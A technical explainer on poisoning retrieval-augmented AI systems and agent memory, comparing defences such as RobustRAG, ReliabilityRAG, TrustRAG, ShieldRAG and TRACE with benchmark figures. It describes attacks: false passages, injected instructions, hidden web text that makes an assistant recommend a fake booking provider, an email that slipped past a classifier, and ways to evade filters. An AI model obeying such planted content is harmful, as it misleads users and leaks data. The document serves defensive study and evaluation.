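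The operator has to assume a limit, k′, on how many retrieved passages are poisoned, and the certificate's proof doesn't apply to a search that exceeds it. Xiang and colleagues mainly assume one in ten, because an attacker would find it hard to get many pages into the top results of a web search engine. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned, far more than that limit allows.

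Free-text answers are harder to count, since "two years" and "24 months" mean the same thing but are different strings. RobustRAG has two methods for them. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to answer again from the frequent keywords without seeing any passages. The second has the model predict each next token from each passage separately, then adds up each token's probabilities across passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

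Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset, each with ten passages from Google Search. The ranges cover two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and both methods for free text.

| Task | Accuracy on clean data | Certified accuracy with one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news questions), multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
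| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

Certified accuracy describes the worst case, and real attacks did less damage than that. With one poisoned passage in ten, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 37% to 80% of short-answer questions against undefended models and 3% to 15% against RobustRAG. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned.

No certificate is possible for a question with only one honest source, because one poisoned passage is enough for a tie, as the last row of the voting table shows. For short answers, the keyword method keeps any keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer, so a single mention is enough when five or fewer passages give an answer. If only the manual and the false wiki page state the X200's warranty period, "two years" and "one year" both survive, and the model has to choose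 between them without seeing the passages they came from.

For most of the test questions that Zhang and colleagues took from Natural Questions, only one of the top five passages contained the right answer. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones also contain the answer.

Isolation also fails when the answer is spread over several passages, as in the earlier question about the motor in the pump that replaced the X200. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShieldRAG* that, with no poison, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81% to 43% on HotpotQA, whose questions often need two documents. Putting two or three passages in each group would help, but then one poisoned passage spoils the whole group's vote.

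### Contradictions and rank

ReliabilityRAG, which Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses the isolated answers only to select passages. The model then writes the final answer from the passages themselves:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and passages that produce "I don't know" drop out.
2. A second model judges whether each pair of answers contradict each other.
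3. Software finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The model answers the question from all the passages in that set.

In the warranty example with k raised to 4, the manual ranks first with "two years", the false page second with "one year" and the service bulletin fourth with "three years for pumps sold since March". The defence discards the third passage, the page of terms, because it gives no period. If the second model labels the three remaining answers as contradicting each other, the largest consistent set contains one passage, and the defence keeps the manual because it ranks highest. A plain vote would have ended in a tie. But the defence discards the bulletin as well as the false page, even though the bulletin is right for a customer who bought the pump in April.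 If the false page had ranked first, the defence would have kept only that page.

The tie-break therefore depends on higher-ranked documents being more reliable. Shen and colleagues designed the method for web search, where decades of anti-spam work make a high rank hard to get. In a company's document assistant, rank may reflect little more than similarity to the question, which the attacker can arrange.

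Shen and colleagues put an injected instruction in one of ten passages and had GPT-4o-mini write the answers. They scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| System | Natural Questions: clean | Attack ranked first | Attack ranked last | Biographies: clean | Attack ranked first | Attack ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 31% | 41% | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 60% | 58% | 59% | 61 | 60 | 61 |
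| ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 60% | 65% | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced performance on clean data. The biography results show the benefit of keeping the retrieved passages, whereas RobustRAG reduces them to keywords, which provide little material for a long text. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

Finding the largest consistent set takes too long with many passages, so for 50 the system uses a shortcut. It draws two passages at random, gets an answer from them, repeats this 20 times and looks for contradictions among the 20 answers. The chance of drawing a passage falls by a tenth with each step down the ranking. On Natural Questions, an attack in 50th place left accuracy unchanged at 69%, while one in first place lowered it to 61%. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the 50th passage has only about a 2% chance of being drawn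 at all in the 20 rounds.

ReliabilityRAG also has a proof, but its conditions are stricter than those of a vote. If the second model never makes a mistake, the method selects exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half are poisoned. If the model can make mistakes, the proof assumes that they are rare and that at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned. The rate at which the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6% when eight passages out of ten are honest, and below about 1% when 40 out of 50 are. The model that Shen and colleagues used gets 9% of cases wrong on a standard benchmark and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Some of those errors wouldn't matter here, but the conditions look hard to meet.

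An attacker who knew the method could avoid contradicting the other passages. Shen and colleagues argue that a worthwhile attack has to produce a different answer, and that the difference will show up as a contradiction. That holds for a question about a warranty period, but it is less convincing for one like "Which pumps are reliable?", where a false page can add a brand without disputing the others. An instruction split across several passages might also get through, because each passage could yield a harmless answer alone and the last step recombines the passages. The main tests varied the number and rank of the poisoned passages, so they covered neither case.

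### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Each defence comes with its own tests, so comparing them requires a common set of attacks. Zhang and colleagues built RAG Security Bench, which includes 13 attacks and seven defences. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions for some of them, with GPT-4o-mini and the top five texts. The last column approximates accuracy on clean data, because it was measured under Phantom, an attack whose texts the undefended search did not retrieve.

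| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Instruction to give a false answer | Instruction to refuse | Accuracy under Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 85% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 7% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 8% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 53% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 82% |

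Poisoned texts made up most of the five retrieved passages in these tests, far more than RobustRAG's guarantee covers. It still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, perhaps because a model that receives only a few keywords relies more on its training. It did worse against poisoned texts containing instructions to refuse. RobustRAG ignores passages that yield "I don't know", and if nearly all of them do, it has almost no keywords left to count.

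InstructRAG shows the model examples of how to explain which documents are useful, and AstuteRAG has it compare the documents with its own knowledge. Both helped a great deal against instructions but hardly at all against PoisonedRAG's plain false statements.

TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. It removes tight clusters of similar documents, then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. But it also had the lowest accuracy in the last column, 17 points below the undefended system. These attackers weren't trying to evade it, whereas the CamoDocs attack spreads its documents out in the embedding space to try to defeat this kind of clustering.

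### ShieldRAG and the model's own knowledge

A vote can't recover the right answer if nearly all the retrieved documents are poisoned. ShieldRAG therefore looks for more evidence:

1. It computes a BM25 score for each retrieved document and drops those that match the question too little or suspiciously well.
2. The model gives an answer from each remaining document.
3. The system rewrites the question once for each of these candidate answers and searches again, leaving out the documents that produced the candidates.
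4. The model extracts the well-supported statements from the new documents and separately writes down what it already knows about the question. It bases the final answer on both.

Wei and colleagues tested ShieldRAG against three attacks: PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and SentAttack, which alters sentences to raise a document's rank. With GPT-4o and five poisoned documents from a single attack, the attacks succeeded 0% to 7% of the time. On clean data, accuracy with ShieldRAG was 86% on HotpotQA (81% without a defence), 94% on Natural Questions (82% without) and 95% on MS-MARCO (91% without).

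The next table shows a harder test, which uses the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and five poisoned documents per question drawn from all three attacks. The last row shows how well the model did with no documents.

| System | HotpotQA: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Natural Questions: clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55% | 10% | 88% | 79% | 30% | 64% |
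| RobustRAG | 43% | 12% | 84% | 56% | 29% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 57% | 45% | 21% | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 63% | 57% | 14% | 87% | 77% | 5% |
| Model without documents | 56% | 56% | – | 81% | 81% | – |

ShieldRAG is clearly the best of the defences, but under attack it did about as well as a model answering without the corpus. The questions come from public datasets, and the models could already answer most of them without documents. GPT-4o got 90% of Natural Questions right this way, compared with 82% for an ordinary RAG system on a clean corpus. A defence that falls back on the model's own answers will score well on such questions. In one of the paper's examples, about the number of seasons of the television series *The O.C.*, the second search found nothing useful and the right answer came from the model's training.

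A model won't know a warranty period that appears only in private documents. ShieldRAG might do badly on the X200 question because the manual would produce one of the candidate answers and the second search would then leave it out, so the system would need another clean page with the same information. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having enough clean evidence. TrustRAG and AstuteRAG also use the model's knowledge, so their results may overstate performance on private corpora just as much.

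Unlike most of the work described here, this paper tests an attacker who knows the defence. On 100 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o rewrote the poisoned documents up to ten times per question, using their BM25 scores to get them past the filter. The average number that survived the filter rose from 1.1 to 2.3 out of five, and attack success rose from 20% to 27%. The gain is modest, but the attacker targeted only the filter. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who learned from the final answers or wrote extra documents for the second search to find. The second search seems weaker than the filter, since it returned poisoned documents for 56% of questions even before rewriting. ShieldRAG also calls the model nine times per question on average and takes nearly five times as long as an ordinary system.

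### Refusing an instruction and doubting a fact

Some models resist poisoned documents without any added defence, but how well they do so depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks against ten models, the newest from early 2025. An injected instruction to give a false answer succeeded 65% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83% to 94% of the time with the other nine. PoisonedRAG, which presented the false answer as a fact, succeeded 56% of the time with Claude and 54% to 76% of the time with the others.

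Tests on newer models show the same pattern. In *Divide and Inject*, the attacker found a whole instruction that worked for over half of the objectives with GPT-4.1 but for almost none with GPT-5.6-Luna. Resistance to false facts has improved much less. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer for at least 30% of questions, and most of the products that Li tested in October 2026 accepted a false security certification. The gap is large, although these experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

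A model can learn a general rule not to follow instructions in retrieved documents. Applying the rule takes no knowledge of pumps or warranties, and the right response is the same whatever the instruction, so a developer can train a model on many invented examples and expect it to cope with new ones. The rule is harder to apply when instructions are addressed to a human reader. A pump manual is full of legitimate instructions of this kind, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient.

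A model can't tell from the wording alone whether "The X200 warranty lasts one year" or "The X200 warranty lasts two years" is true. A model trained to distrust unfamiliar claims would also reject a genuine change to the warranty. To identify the false sentence, the model needs other evidence, such as a second document, its own memory or a record of how reliable the source has been. Some current models use such a record when given one, as GPT-6 Sol did in *What Counts as Evidence?*, while others largely ignore it. The model's memory doesn't help with a company's own facts, so the operator has to supply the second document or a record of who wrote the first.

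## Who may write to the index, and how poisoned content is removed

A company can decide which accounts may change its warranty page, record each change and undo it later. None of this requires a filter that can judge whether a sentence such as "The X200 warranty lasts one year" is suspicious or false.

### Controls that ignore the text

The table compares five such controls in three kinds of system. The entries are reasoning from how the attacks work, not measurements.

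| Control | Company wiki | Email assistant | Open web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Only the service department can edit warranty pages | Little use, because strangers must be able to send email | The operator can only choose which sites to search |
| Separate indexes | Wiki pages no longer compete with manuals for places | Questions about internal files don't search outside email | Works only for subjects with a list of trusted sites |
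| Recorded origin | Identifies the account behind a page and its other edits | Identifies senders outside the company | Identifies the site, but not the person behind a forum post |
| Review before indexing | A second person checks each change | Too many messages | Too many pages |
| Limits after reading outside text | A false answer still reaches the customer | Can stop data from leaving | Can stop purchases, but not false answers |

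Write permissions would probably have kept the false X200 page off the wiki, unless its author worked in the service department or had stolen a password. But permissions are often loose. In *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), a post on the Taiwanese site iThome, Eric (2026) lists common gaps: outside collaborators can edit official policies, crawled websites keep a high trust score after their domains change hands, and reviewers check a file's format but not its content.

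Separate indexes prevent documents from one source from displacing those from another. If manuals, terms and bulletins had their own index, with three places reserved in the results, the service bulletin in the first warranty example would stay in third place whatever anyone wrote on the wiki. A separate index for outside email would also have kept the EchoLeak email away from confidential files for most questions. It would not help when an employee asks whether the contract covers a customer's complaint, because answering that requires both outside email and confidential files.

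This depends on correct labels, which are easily lost when people copy text. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the wiki, the system records the employee as the author and treats the supplier's claims as trusted. A useful record for each chunk therefore includes the original source of any copied text, along with the file, version, account and approval. The system has to write this record itself, since an author can forge a title.

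A reviewer needs to know the correct warranty period and to see the text the loader extracts, because a hidden sentence won't be visible on the displayed page. Showing only the changes helps, since a switch from "two years" to "one year" is easier to spot in a list of edits than on a full page. But review delays genuine corrections, including urgent ones, so it makes most sense for pages where a mistake would have serious consequences.

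### Limits after reading outside content

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters its context. The system can block automatic tool use or ask the user to confirm each action. This works even when an injection goes undetected. But an email assistant reads outside text in most of its tasks, so it would constantly ask for confirmation, and people who see the same request all day tend to approve it.

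The restriction also has to cover more than tools, because blocking tools would not have stopped EchoLeak's image request. MITRE describes instructions that tell the model to wait for a later request, when the system may have lifted the restriction. Keeping the restriction for the whole conversation would help, unless the assistant has saved the instruction to its memory.

Such limits only reduce the consequences of false facts. If an assistant can quote the warranty but can't reject a claim by itself, a person still has a chance to notice the mistake.

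### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

When a customer complains about a wrong answer, the operator needs to know what the model read. Repeating the search may not reveal this, because the index may have changed. The system should therefore log the question, the version of each retrieved chunk, which chunks entered the prompt, and the answer.

With that log, an investigator can remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. If the false answer disappears only when the wiki page is missing, the page caused it. The test fails when several passages contain the same false claim. If there are three copies, removing one doesn't change the answer, so each copy looks harmless.

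*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of agreement as a warning sign. Its method, TRACE, runs after the search and before the model answers, so it doesn't need a wrong answer to start from. It flags the retrieved passages as a set. An investigator could also run it later on logged passages.

TRACE measures the influence of each token in a passage as

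influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁ … xₙ)‖

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding, the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ, and y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The result is large if a small change to the token's embedding would strongly change the probability that the model writes y. The method then has four steps:

1. It finds the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. Adjacent tokens become one phrase.
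2. It keeps the phrases that recur in at least a₁ passages.
3. It repeats the calculation with each of those phrases in place of y, now taking the top three tokens per passage.
4. It raises an alert if any token recurs in at least a₂ passages.

If four passages claim that the warranty lasts one year, "one year" should remain after all four steps, and the alert would include it. The investigator can then look up which passages contain the phrase and which accounts wrote them.

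Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with six small open models on the PoisonedRAG questions, again with five poisoned texts for five places. With a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 3, TRACE flagged an average of 88% of poisoned sets and 13% of clean ones across three of the models. It identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of the poisoned sets.

With thresholds of 3 and 2, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of poisoned sets on those three models, but its lowest false-alarm rate, about 8%, required thresholds of 4 and 4. An earlier method, RAGForensics, starts from an answer that somebody already doubts and uses a language model to examine the texts. It caught 85% to 99% and took 5 to 17 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 9 seconds for TRACE. That comparison used TRACE's most sensitive setting and left out false alarms.

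When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber genuine alerts. Suppose one question in 1,000 retrieves a poisoned set. Out of 100,000 questions, TRACE would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 13,000, so only about one alert in 150 would be genuine. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screening step. It is better suited to investigating answers that customers dispute. If poisoning caused half of those answers, about 87% of the alerts on them would be genuine.

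TRACE also can't distinguish agreement on a true claim from agreement on a false one. On 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three passages supporting the right answer, its false-alarm rate was 39%. Extra clean pages that help protect a subject against poisoning would therefore also cause more alerts.

A single poisoned page can escape TRACE because there is no repetition across documents to detect. PoisonedRAG succeeds less often when attackers plant fewer documents, as Chen and colleagues argue of such attacks generally, but a single AuthChain document usually succeeded. TRACE also needs the model's gradients, which a company that rents a model through an API doesn't have.

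### One refund policy, from edit to rebuild

Eric used an invented refund policy that allows returns for 30 days to test what happens after an investigator deletes the false page. The system answers from a processed copy of the policy, not from the original.

| Event | Valid version at the source | Version the search uses |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's owner publishes an approved version | 30 days | – |
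| The system builds the index | 30 days | 30 days |
| An outside editor changes the policy without review | 180 days | 30 days |
| The system rebuilds the index | 180 days | 180 days |
| The company revokes the edit | 30 days | 180 days |
| The system rebuilds the index again | 30 days | 30 days |

Eric ran five queries after each build and five after the revocation. All five queries after the revocation still retrieved the 180-day version and passed it to the model, although an administrator who checked the source would have seen 30 days. After the last rebuild, no query retrieved it.

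The experiment used one policy, a keyword search and a single result, so the outcome follows from the design. It shows how the problem can happen, but not how common it is. Eric names several ordinary causes, including failed rebuild jobs, blocked queues, caches that keep entries too long and deletions that stop halfway. In the third row, the source was already wrong while the search result was still correct, so an approval check before the rebuild would have kept the false version out of the index.

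Rebuilding the index may not remove all the poisoned content. A cache may return a stored answer containing "180 days" without searching the index. Restoring a backup can bring back the old chunks. If the system has summarised the company's policies, the summary is a new document whose chunks remain after the original is deleted. MITRE describes an attack in which a false document sits inside a legitimate entry and the model mistakes it for a separate search result. The operator can't delete the false document directly because the index has no separate entry for it.

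This cleanup is manageable if each chunk, cached answer and summary lists the versions it came from, because the system can then find everything derived from the revoked policy. The system could also check each retrieved chunk against the source's current status before passing it to the model. This adds one lookup per chunk, but it would have kept the 180-day version from the model immediately.

### What an assistant remembers

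Many assistants save facts from one conversation for use in later ones. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes a security analyst, David Kasabji, who explains that a prompt injection typically stops working when the conversation ends, whereas a false memory can resurface weeks later. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two formulas:

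Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After each session, the agent's memory is updated from a record of that session, including any documents the agent read. A poisoned document enters memory only through the record of the session in which the agent read it. When the user makes a request in a later session, the agent retrieves relevant memories, so deleting the document doesn't change what it retrieves. If the agent repeats the document's false claim in a later session, the update may save the claim again, and deleting the first memory would leave the second.

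Write permissions are less useful for protecting an agent's memory because the agent is the authorised writer. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on a defence for agent memory, notes that attackers use the same path the agent uses to save useful information. If several people share one memory, an attacker may not need a document. In the MINJA attack, the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. SMSR reports that about 98% of the false records reached the memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that the attack then succeeded over 70% of the time, but also cites a January 2026 paper that describes the test conditions as idealised.

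The same article describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company. Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. The source is the most useful of these for removal, because it lets the user delete everything saved from one page. Forcepoint would also hold back any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it, but if the false claim was saved first, this would delay the true one.

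*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories aggressively makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison, and that existing defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker plants false records of past experience, which the agent imitates in similar tasks until someone purges the memory. A full purge also erases the useful memories. Selective removal would be better, but there is little evidence on how well it works. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of documents that plant false memories, did not systematically test deletion, correction, user review or editing memories according to their source.

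### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST ask for

In August 2026 the software-security organisation OWASP (2026) updated its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Going by Eric's summary of the categories, the false warranty page counts as data poisoning, EchoLeak as prompt injection, and GASLITE's optimised triggers as an embedding weakness.

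The OWASP list offers guidance rather than certification, but some of its advice is easy to check. The previous edition's entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, recommended that developers track the origins and transformations of their data. An auditor could test this by picking 20 chunks at random and asking for the history of each.

MITRE lists "RAG Poisoning" as a separate technique, covering both false information and injected instructions. It rates the technique "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized". Its countermeasures include a full change history for each dataset and, for memory, known good versions that operators can restore. An entry on red teams (people who attack a system with its owner's permission), added in July 2026, comes closest to a testable requirement. In it, MITRE tells operators to set success criteria in advance, retest systems after a fix and turn confirmed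 failures into permanent tests. But MITRE leaves the criteria to the operator, including how many poisoned documents a system should withstand and how quickly a deleted one must disappear.

The US standards agency NIST treats poisoning as a separate category of attack, alongside evasion and privacy attacks, according to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*. The NIST report, AI 100-2e2025, is a taxonomy, so it is mainly useful here for giving operators and auditors common terms.

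An operator can turn this advice into a test by adding a harmless page about an invented pump, confirming that the assistant quotes the pump's warranty, and then deleting the page. The operator then repeats a fixed set of questions in both new and existing conversations and records how long the invented warranty keeps appearing.
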